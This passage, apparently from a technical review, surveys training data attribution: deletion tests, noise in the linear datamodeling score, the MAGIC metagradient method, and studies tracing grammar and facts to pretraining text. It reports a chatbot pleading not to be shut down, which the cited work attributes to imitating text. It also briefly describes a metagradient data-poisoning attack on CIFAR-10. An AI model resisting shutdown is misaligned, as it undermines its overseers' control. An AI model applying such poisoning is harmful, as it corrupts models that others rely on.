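The brittleness test comes closer to measuring behavior, because it measures how many of the highest-scoring examples must be removed before the retrained model gets a particular answer wrong. Ilyas and colleagues ran it on 300 random CIFAR-10 test photographs. For each one, they removed the 10 training photographs with the largest datamodel weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, retraining each time. They estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, then added 20% to be safe.

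About half of the test photographs needed 250 or fewer deletions from the training data, or at most 0.5% of it, to be misclassified. A fifth needed fewer than 40. Retraining without the estimated set confirmed the misclassification for more than 90% of the 300 photographs. The best of the other methods for choosing deletions, which included influence functions, needed more than 600 to flip a fifth of the photographs. Changing labels had a larger effect than deleting photographs, since mislabeling 35 training photographs was enough to flip half of the answers.

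These are large effects from small amounts of data, and they show that scores can be used to find deletions that change a model's answers. But each set of deletions was chosen for one photograph. If 100 test photographs each depended on a separate set of 250 training examples, flipping all of them would take 25,000 deletions, or half the training set. In practice the sets would partly overlap. Removing a chatbot habit that appears across thousands of prompts would probably also take many deletions, unless the same few examples cause it everywhere.

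The number of deletions also depends on how close the answer was to flipping, so the count is most useful for comparing methods on the same queries. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods this way on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs and allows deletions only from the query's class. Without that restriction, methods could have an advantage just because they tend to pick examples from that class.

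### Noise in the retrained models

A low LDS can come from poor attribution scores or from noise in the test. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured three sources of error: random variation between retrained models, randomness in the attribution method, and the limited number of training subsets.

The first can be severe. Let σ_F² be the variance of the output from one subset to another, after averaging over all possible seeds, and let σ_ε² be the variance between seeds on the same subset. Averaging R seeds reduces the noise variance to σ_ε²/R. The noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. But it raises the variance of the outputs from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. Since a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, a true correlation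 of ρ appears as

measured correlation = ρ / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F²

Vary and colleagues estimated λ, the noise-to-signal ratio, from large collections of retrained models. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small image network, ResNet-9, on 300 random halves with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 models in all. They also fine-tuned two small language models. One was BERT, on a task called QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The other was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text from a dataset called WikiText-2. Using the median λ for each, the formula gives these readings for a method whose true correlation is 0.50:

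| Dataset and model | Median λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, even a method that predicted the average outputs perfectly would reach only 0.48 with one seed and 0.77 with the usual five. Park and colleagues used five, so by this formula their method's 0.30 to 0.36 corresponds to roughly 0.39 to 0.47 without the noise. Values from different datasets are also hard to compare. With one seed, a method with a true correlation of 0.30 on QNLI would score 0.28 and look better than the method with a true correlation of 0.50 on CIFAR-10.

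The ratio of 3.43 is also evidence that most training data matter little to a typical query. The corresponding ratio of standard deviations is about 1.85, so changing the random seed moved the margin on a typical CIFAR-10 photograph almost twice as much as drawing a different half of the training data. The ratios for the language models were much lower, probably in part because every fine-tuning run of a large pretrained model starts from mostly the same parameters, whereas the image networks started from random ones.

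The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the LDS is a rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one to the other by assuming that the summed scores and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. In 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the two kinds of correlation differed by at most about 0.02, and the conversion predicted the difference to within 0.006.

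They estimate the noise variance and subtract it instead of averaging the noise away. Suppose σ_F² is 1, σ_ε² is 3.43, and each subset has two seeds. The averaged outputs then have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.30. The disagreement between the two seeds on each subset, averaged over subsets, gives a noise variance estimate of 3.43. Subtracting half of that from 2.715 recovers the variance of 1, and with it the correlation of 0.50.

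For a fixed amount of compute, averaging over more seeds per subset leaves fewer subsets, so the correction takes less compute than averaging. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction left much less bias than 20 seeds without it. Vary and colleagues could also reproduce the usual five-seed LDS, noise included, with two to five times fewer training runs.

Using too few subsets also caused a substantial part of the error in these experiments, because it pulls the rank correlation toward zero. By the formula for this bias, a true rank correlation of 0.48 would appear on average as 0.44 with 10 subsets and 0.476 with 100. With the bias corrected, 32 subsets on CIFAR-10 gave as accurate an estimate as 96 had without the correction. Randomness in the attribution method lowers the LDS for the same reason that training noise does, but averaging the attribution scores over several models improves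 the method as well as the measurement. Two sets of scores were usually enough to predict how much averaging over more sets would help.

A corrected LDS describes the average over many training runs, but someone who deletes data and retrains once gets a single, noisy run. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem in *MAGIC* by fixing the random choices, and their LDS values are much higher.

### Other reasons for a low score

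The settings of an attribution method can matter as much as the choice of method. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the damping term of one influence function method from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its LDS. Keeping more numbers per gradient made Park and colleagues' method worse when damping was low, but better once Wang and colleagues had tuned the damping. The best settings varied between datasets, and finding them by LDS requires the retraining that the scores are supposed to replace. Published comparisons may therefore partly reflect how carefully each method was tuned.

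Several methods try to explain one particular training run, while the LDS evaluates scores against a whole family of runs, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and computed scores with Park and colleagues' method, which had an LDS of 0.161. Scores computed from GPT-2 before fine-tuning had a slightly higher LDS, 0.182. Scores from a model that had never trained on the dataset therefore ranked its subsets about as well as scores from the model they were meant to explain. A pretrained model's gradients already indicate which texts would push it in similar directions, and an LDS at this level does not show that the scores capture anything more.

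*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) makes the more general point that two exact influence rankings can disagree because they measure different things, as Bae and colleagues argued for retraining and the PBRF. A low LDS is therefore evidence only that a method predicts the effects of retraining poorly.

### When examples interact

The LDS adds up the scores in each subset, which assumes that effects are additive. This assumption fails when a model can answer a question if its training data include either of two interchangeable documents. It also fails when the model needs both documents because each contains half of the answer. In both cases, a linear datamodel gives each document a weight of 0.5, because adding the document helps in about half of all random subsets. These are the subsets without the other document in the first case, and the subsets with it in the second.

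| Documents removed from the full dataset | True drop in accuracy | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Linear datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two interchangeable documents | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both interchangeable documents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One of two documents needed together | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both documents needed together | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The datamodel correctly predicts the effect of removing both documents because its weights come from subsets in which either could be missing. It loses this advantage when there are more copies. With ten interchangeable documents, adding one helps only if the other nine are absent, so each weight falls to 1/512. The datamodel then predicts that removing all ten lowers accuracy by 0.02, but the true drop is 1.

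Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, replace the sum with a formula that can represent such interactions. They first divide the training data into groups. In the simpler of their two versions, the prediction is a sum of a few products, and each product has one factor per group:

predicted outcome = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ)

If a question needs four groups together, the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ describes it exactly, while a linear formula cannot. Adding a term for every combination would also work, but 24 groups have nearly 17 million combinations, whereas five products need only 240 numbers. The other version, called a tensor train, links the groups in a chain of small matrices.

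Heidari and colleagues tested the linear datamodel and the tensor train on an artificial task built to contain strong interactions. A small language model had to apply three operations in a row, for example starting from 2 and adding 4, 7 and 3 to reach 16. Several of the 24 groups of training data taught the same operation, so they could replace one another, but the model needed a group for every operation in a question. They trained models on 1,024 subsets and used the results to predict the outcomes for other subsets. The normalized squared error was 0.669 for the linear datamodel, 0.348 for a datamodel with terms for pairs of groups, and 0.071 for the tensor train.

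A developer would care most about the deletion that removes every group teaching one operation. For this deletion, the tensor train's typical error was 1.40, about half the linear datamodel's 2.74, though the improvement was smaller than for random subsets. A datamodel with terms for up to three groups had predicted random subsets much better than the linear one, but it did worse here, with an error of 3.87.

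Interactions mattered less in more ordinary fine-tuning. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on subsets of facts linking people to sports and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in outcomes on new subsets, and a single sum-of-products model explained 67%. On a news classification task, the tensor train had slightly lower errors than the alternatives at one budget of training runs, but simpler methods did better over the full range. All of these models still have to be fitted to retraining results, and they predict the effects of whole groups of data, so someone has to decide in advance which examples belong together.

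## Exact influence for a single training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the influence function exactly for deep networks, whereas most other methods approximate it from the finished model. MAGIC predicts how a single training run would have turned out without some of its data. For small random deletions, the predicted losses match those of the retrained models in value as well as in rank order.

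### Differentiating through training

MAGIC treats a whole training run as one long calculation. The inputs are the weights on the training examples, and the output is the measurement on the query. Everything else stays fixed, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. The derivative of the output with respect to an example's weight is that example's score. Since removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, the prediction is

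predicted output = output with all the data − sum of the removed examples' scores

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and trains for two steps. The first step moves θ halfway toward the number 4, and the second moves it halfway toward the number 10. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the two numbers, the steps are

θ₁ = ½ · w₁ · 4

θ₂ = θ₁ + ½ · w₂ · (10 − θ₁)

With both weights at 1, θ goes from 0 to 2 and then to 6. To get the scores, we work backward from the final value. Here θ₂ changes by ½ · (10 − 2) = 4 per unit of w₂, so the 10 has a score of 4. The second step halves any change in θ₁ because it closes half the gap to 10. Since θ₁ changes by 2 per unit of w₁, the 4 has a score of ½ · 2 = 1.

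| Removed | Predicted final θ | Actual final θ |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 | 5 | 5 |
| The 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The scores are exact derivatives, but their sum still gives the wrong prediction for removing both numbers, because the effect of each number depends on whether the other is present.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call a derivative through training a metagradient. Their algorithm for computing it, REPLAY, does the same backward calculation for large models:

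1. Train the model with all random choices fixed, and save its state at a few points. The state includes the parameters and the optimizer's running averages.
2. Compute the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one update. Use the gradient to work out how the weight of each example in that batch affected the final measurement.
4. Carry the gradient back through the update to the state before it, and repeat until the start of training.
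5. Add up each example's contributions from all the updates in which it appeared.

The backward pass needs every intermediate state in reverse order. Saving them all would take too much storage, so REPLAY reruns short stretches of training from the nearest saved state. For 1,000 updates split ten ways at each level, this takes on the order of 30 saved states and four times the usual number of training steps. Quirke and colleagues' library adds a variant that saves more states and recomputes less.

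### Why training must be smooth

Deleting an example changes its weight by a full unit, so the derivative predicts the effect well only if the output changes at a fairly steady rate over that range. Extrapolating is reasonable if doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles its effect, but if the effect varies erratically, even an exact derivative is little help in predicting what a deletion will do.

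Standard training is often not smooth in this sense. Engstrom and colleagues found that it frequently gave metagradients that were infinite or unhelpful for improving the training setup. To test for smoothness, they trained a model three times: on the original data, on slightly altered data, and on data altered twice as much in the same direction. Training counts as smooth if most parameters move in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third.

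Training an image classifier became smoother with a wider network, scaled-down final outputs, and normalization of each layer's values before the activation function instead of after it. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. For language models trained with the Adam optimizer, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root that Adam uses to scale its steps.

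These changes must be made before training, so MAGIC may not work for a model already trained without them. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that starting with a few hundred ordinary training steps was enough to make the rest of training smooth, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

### Tests on random deletions

Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without a random 1% of the training photographs, and compared the losses predicted by their method, MAGIC, with the actual losses on 50 test photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, on about 270,000 instruction examples and measured its loss on multiple-choice questions. MAGIC's rank correlation on this task was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

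These correlations do not show that the predictions are the right size. The evidence for that comes from plots of predicted against actual loss for a randomly chosen test example in each setting. MAGIC's predictions lay close to the true losses without rescaling. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot.

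Quirke and colleagues repeated the language-model test with their own implementation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times on reduced data, and compared four methods on 50 test passages:

| Method | How it treats training | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every update | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | Splits training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each | 0.387 | 0.431 |
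| EK-FAC | Uses the finished model only | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | Uses the finished model only, with compressed gradients | 0.184 | 0.206 |

They recommend using the method closest to full differentiation that compute allows. MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate states of the model, which the developers of many open models do not release. For those models, outside researchers can use the two methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

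### Larger deletions and longer runs

Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured this decline on CIFAR-10, where the LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both levels. Fine-tuning changes a model less than training from scratch does, which may be why the linear prediction stayed more accurate.

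All of these tests removed examples at random. Gunn (2026) points out in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that random deletions may not represent important uses such as removing many closely related examples. Exact differentiation would not have helped with the ten identical points in the earlier line-fitting example, because it gives the same prediction there as the ordinary influence function.

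Long training runs add another difficulty. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch for 30,518 steps. As they worked backward through training, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, doubling about every 140 to 175 steps. By the end, 45% of the scores had overflowed. Capping the gradient removed the overflow, but the LDS was then only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 retrained models per run, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Adding a larger constant to Adam's square root didn't help, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all.

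Scores were much better for short stretches of the same kind of training. With 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. A few hundred steps is not a universal limit, since Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 runs had 600, though with larger batches and a training recipe chosen for smoothness. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studied related methods and found that the learning rate and training length determined much of their error.

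### Accurate predictions of tiny changes

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the loss changed. They trained a model with 152 million parameters on web text and synthetic arithmetic. They tested it on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order absent from the training data. At four points in training, they continued for 100 steps on new data. They then repeated those steps 48 times, each time without a random 1% of the data.

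| Stage | Problems solved at the start (of 200) | Loss | Standard deviation of the change in loss | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appeared | 0 | 0.342 | 0.00027 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.101 | 0.00023 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.0067 | 0.000077 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.00055 | 0.0000061 | 0.991 |

In the first row, the scores ranked the deletions almost perfectly, but a typical deletion changed the loss by less than a thousandth of its value. A change of 0.00027 in log-probability would move an answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.6998. The changes were small partly because the test removed only 256 random blocks of text from a short stretch of training. Even so, a method with an LDS of 0.99 may be predicting differences that no user would notice.

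Removing a whole category of data had a much larger effect. Lee and colleagues started from the point in training where the skill was appearing, deleted one type of arithmetic text, and trained for eight passes over the remaining data. The model solved no problems without the worked examples and 126 without the isolated arithmetic facts, compared with an average of 148 when an equal amount of random data was removed.

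The collapse would have been hard to predict from the individual scores. Blocks of worked examples had an average score close to zero, and they were about two and a half times as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. The worked examples were the only training text in the format of the test, so the model may have lost the ability to use that format rather than the ability to do arithmetic.

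### One model or many possible models

Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice, so the irreducible part of the error is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle. But each score then describes only one run.

In the two-step example, reversing the order changes the score of the 4 from 1 to −0.5. If the model trains on the 10 first and the 4 second, θ goes from 0 to 5 and then to 4.5, so removing the 4 raises the final value to 5. Both scores are correct for their own runs. If the order is random, the expected effect is the average of the two scores, 0.25.

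Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real training. Rankings of individual blocks from runs with different seeds had correlations between 0.00 and 0.08, so the top-scoring blocks from one run were almost useless for predicting those from another. The types of data with the most extreme scores were much more consistent across runs.

To explain why a particular chatbot begged not to be shut down, a researcher needs to compare its training run with the same run without certain documents. A developer deciding which documents to leave out of the next model needs an average over seeds, because that model has not been trained yet. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs can provide this, but it takes several times as much compute.

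Averaging over training runs can also hide an increase in the risk a developer most needs to know about. Suppose ten runs all produce models that show a harmful behavior in 5% of responses. After a change to the data, nine runs produce models that never show it and one produces a model that shows it in half of its responses. The average is still 5%, but the risk of releasing a very harmful model has gone up.

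In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose scoring examples by their effect on the whole distribution of models that training could produce. The score can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal would make the results less variable, and retraining confirmed that it did.

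They also blame training noise, not influence functions, for poor results in leave-one-out tests. They prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through training converges to the ordinary influence function as training goes on, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. Fine-tuning usually stops long before that, which may be one reason EK-FAC did so much worse than MAGIC on GPT-2.

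### The cost of many queries

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, this takes 15 minutes on a single GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. But the compute needed for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of queries, whereas scoring 500 photographs separately with MAGIC would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

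A researcher who only needs the average loss over 500 prompts needs only one backward pass, because the average is a single measurement. A pass on the sum of two losses returns the sum of their scores, and other weighted combinations work the same way. Chen and colleagues use this property to estimate separate scores for many queries. Their methods choose a limited number of combinations, run one backward pass on each, and approximate each query's scores as a mixture of the results. An extra forward calculation after each pass is used to find the proportions of the mixture.

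With 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, the better of their two methods for predicting retraining, SPELL, had these LDS values:

| Dataset | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes (exact MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Children's stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the compute therefore gives well under half of the LDS. The other method, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the scores themselves. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, it captured about 97% of the total squared size of the scores, but its LDS was only 0.34. This can happen when a few queries have much larger scores than the rest, because the LDS weights all queries equally. MAGE may therefore be better for finding the queries that a deletion would change most.

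Gunn proposes a method that avoids both the separate passes and the assumption that effects add up. It also uses higher-order derivatives, which capture interactions between examples. In the two-step example, adding the second-order term makes the prediction for removing both numbers exact. The researcher can choose what to measure after the compute-intensive calculation is finished. The compute required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much. The accuracy guarantee assumes that higher-order effects shrink quickly, which Gunn has checked only on a very small language model.

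### From loss to accuracy

MAGIC can use any differentiable measurement. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to robots, scoring recorded demonstrations by their effect on how well a trained controller performs in a new environment. The language-model tests above measured only loss.

Engstrom and colleagues provide some evidence that using metagradients to alter training data can also change a model's accuracy. They chose instruction examples for Gemma-2B with metagradients, updating the selection and recomputing the metagradient several times instead of extrapolating once. Compared with training on all the data, training on the selected data raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks. The effect was larger when they used metagradients to corrupt a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, which lowered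 a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had lowered it only to 91%.

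## Grammar and facts removed from pretraining data

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they predict text from a large corpus. The first influence scores for large language models were for pretraining text, and nobody checked them by retraining the models. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of this work for general readers, repeatedly retraining the models on modified datasets would have been too expensive.

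### Influential passages in large models

For most outputs, they searched at least 10 million passages, a fraction of the pretraining corpus. In the smallest model, the top passages tended to share a phrase with the output but not its subject. For example, one output solved an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips, and one of its top passages came from a court case about the clips that secure an elevator car. In the largest model, the second-ranked passage for the same output counted the friendships in a group of girls, step by step.

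The elevator passage scored 0.411 and the friendship passage 0.081. In several other examples too, the small model's less relevant passage had the larger score. Only retraining could have shown whether the elevator passage affected the small model more than the friendship passage affected the other model.

The scores roughly followed a power law, so a small fraction of the passages accounted for most of the total influence. But even the top passages had little influence individually, which Anthropic describes as much smaller than the information content (negative log-probability) of a typical sentence. This suggests that the models were not reciting single passages and that deleting one passage would change very little.

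When choosing examples to show, Grosse and colleagues usually skipped passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They left open whether such passages were errors or real influences. They also concluded that role-playing, such as the chatbot's plea not to be shut down, comes from imitating similar text and not from sophisticated planning, but this conclusion depends on the accuracy of the ranking.

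### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used models small enough to retrain. Their experiment in *Under the Influence* had three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and use a filter to find the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep the test questions that only the model trained on all the data answers correctly.
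3. Compute attribution scores for those questions, and count how many of the ten top-scoring sentences contain the property.

The filter selected which sentences to remove, so the retraining measured the effect of removing the property's sentences as a group, not the effect of removing the highest-scoring sentences.

The models had the architecture of GPT-2 and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English text. The grammar questions were minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total log-probability, so guessing would give 50%. There were four patterns:

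- Existential "there" allows some quantifiers but not others, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Reflexives must agree with their subject, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".
- Wh-islands restrict how questions can be formed, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation or a question, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".

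The table gives the results for 5.6 billion tokens. The last column is the share of the ten top-scoring sentences that contained the pattern. The scores come from K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC.

| Pattern | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Drop in points | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 32.0 | 51% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 25.1 | 30% |
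| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 14.2 | 50% |
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 6.8 | 86% |

The size of the drop depends on how the models' preferences are measured. Total log-probability favors shorter sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues divided the log-probability by the number of tokens, removing negative polarity items lowered accuracy from 99% to 91%, a drop of 8 points instead of 32. The drop for reflexives shrank by half, and the results for the other two patterns did not change.

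The results also depended on the choice of test pairs. On a standard set of pairs for negative polarity items, removal hardly changed accuracy at 5.6 billion tokens, and at 130 million it raised accuracy from 47% to 63%. Some of those pairs contrast a correct sentence such as "Many skateboards also roll" with an incorrect one such as "Many skateboards ever roll". A model trained without the word "ever" can easily pass these without having learned where the word belongs. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore used 100 pairs from another dataset for the results in the table.

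### A small average drop in factual accuracy

For facts, they removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part if its name was fairly rare. They counted a fact as correct if the model ranked the right answer first in all three phrasings of the question. On facts with enough support in the training data, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

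These averages combine losses with gains:

| Training data | Known before removal | Lost | Newly known | Known after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 billion tokens of mixed text | 113 of 601 | 52 | 30 | 91 |
| Wikipedia | 659 of 3,221 | 261 | 158 | 556 |

The models lost 40% to 46% of the facts they had learned, so a drop of three or four points greatly understates the effect. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. For example, a model trained on little text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it can correctly answer Prague instead. Training noise is another possible cause, because the team trained each model only once and gave the two models their data in different orders. If noise produced some of the gains, it probably produced some of the losses too.

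### Why finding the data did not predict the effect

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences for a minimal pair by subtracting each sentence's score for the ungrammatical version from its score for the grammatical one. The two versions share most of their words, so the subtraction cancels much of the influence unrelated to the grammar. Ranking by the grammatical version alone worked about as well for existential "there" and wh-islands, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. Outside such tests, researchers usually have no matching wrong answer to subtract.

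By this ranking, the scores were best at finding sentences with existential "there", the pattern whose removal lowered accuracy the least. One likely reason for the small drop is that the filter left many of these sentences in the training data. In a hand-checked sample, it caught 78% of them. If it missed a similar share in the whole corpus, the remaining sentences may have been enough for the model to learn a common and easy pattern. The results for smaller datasets fit this explanation. With only 68 million tokens, the filter would have missed far fewer sentences, and removal lowered accuracy by 23 points instead of 7.

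The filter for wh-islands caught only 62% of the relevant sentences, yet accuracy fell by 14 points. Wh-islands are rare in written text and were harder for the models, so the training data probably had fewer examples beyond what the models needed. An attribution score for one sentence doesn't show how many other sentences a model could learn the same thing from.

Accuracy can also miss smaller changes in the models' preferences, and both models answered 912 of the 1,000 pairs for existential "there" correctly.

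The 86% figure comes from the 69 pairs that the model got right with the full data and wrong after removal. For negative polarity items there were only 33 such pairs. These figures therefore measure how well the scores find the relevant sentences when removal is already known to change the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the share of relevant sentences was usually higher for these pairs than for pairs that did not go from right to wrong, but the difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands.

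Some of the affected pairs may have changed by chance. For reflexives at 68 million tokens, 276 answers went from right to wrong after removal, but 312 went from wrong to right. At 5.6 billion tokens, 354 went from right to wrong and only 103 from wrong to right, so the removal is more likely to have caused the losses there.

A keyword search is a useful comparison because it does not use the model. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It was perfect at finding sentences with reflexives and matched K-FAC on wh-islands. A list of relevant examples is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what affected the model.

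The scores were worse at finding the sentences behind facts. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact in the mixed corpus, and 26% did in Wikipedia. Both figures would probably have been lower in a search of the full data. To save computation, Sindlinger and colleagues scored all the sentences for the fact in question but only a sample of 5 million others, about 3% of each corpus, so the relevant sentences had far fewer competitors.

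### How normalization changes the ranking

In the Wikipedia model, 22% of the top ten sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame unit normalization, which divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts.

Suppose every token in a text contributes a gradient of length 1. A mention of Buenos Aires points in the query's direction, and every other token points in its own direction at right angles to the rest. Without a curvature correction, the scores are:

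| Text | Score before normalization | Length of gradient | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date line with 4 tokens and one mention | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Article with 100 tokens and one mention | 1 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Article with 100 tokens and three mentions | 3 | 10.3 | 0.29 |

Before normalization, the article with three mentions has three times the predicted effect of the date line, but after normalization the date line ranks first. The article's other 97 tokens turn its gradient away from the query's direction without reducing its effect on the query.

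Researchers normalize because not normalizing can be much worse. In real models, unrelated gradients are not exactly at right angles, so a long text with a large gradient can get a high score through accidental overlap. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages used to pretrain a model with 8 billion parameters and found that, without normalization, long, irrelevant passages often ranked at the top.

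Retraining such a model was out of the question, so they used the tail-patch test, which gives the finished model one extra training step on a single passage. They averaged the change in the probability of the correct answer over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts:

| Method of choosing passages | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity without normalization | +0.04% |
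| BM25 keyword search | +0.83% |
| Gradient similarity with normalization | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | +2.11% |

Both versions of gradient similarity in the table rescale the gradients as an optimizer does. TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues propose, also normalizes the gradients and adds a curvature correction. This correction reduces the weight of directions common to all the queries, such as those tied to the wording of the questions.

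The benefit of normalization is surprising, because it can lower the scores of passages that strongly affect the query if they also strongly affect everything else. Chang and colleagues conclude that in practice it mostly removes noise. A normalized score may therefore rank passages better, but it discards the relative sizes of the predicted effects. Multiplying the score by the length of the training gradient would restore those sizes, along with the noise.

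In another experiment, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, including some known to state the facts being tested. One training step on a sentence that stated a fact raised that fact's probability by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for sentences TrackStar chose and 0.41% for those BM25 chose. Many of the influential passages only mentioned one of the names in the fact or made a certain kind of answer more likely in general.

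The sentences stating a fact may still be important despite these results. The finished model may already have learned what it could from them, in which case another copy adds little. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, deleting all of them came with the loss of two-fifths or more of the known facts. The tail-patch test cannot detect this kind of dependence because it only adds examples.

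### Deleting the highest-scoring sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used attribution scores to choose which training data to remove. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on minimal pairs for 15 grammatical patterns. They wanted to know how models learn a pattern from sentences that do not contain it. For example, "those products" may help a model learn that "this sketch" is correct and "this sketches" is not, even though the nouns differ.

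Their measurement function was close to the behavior they tested. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth loss:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The gradient gives each pair a weight of σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the two sentences are equally probable and about 0.05 when m = 3. The scores therefore give the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right.

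For each pattern, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that contained it and deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) from the rest. They then retrained the model from the same starting parameters with the same data order. For the random-removal baseline, they deleted 60,000 sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. They repeated the comparison with five sets of starting parameters.

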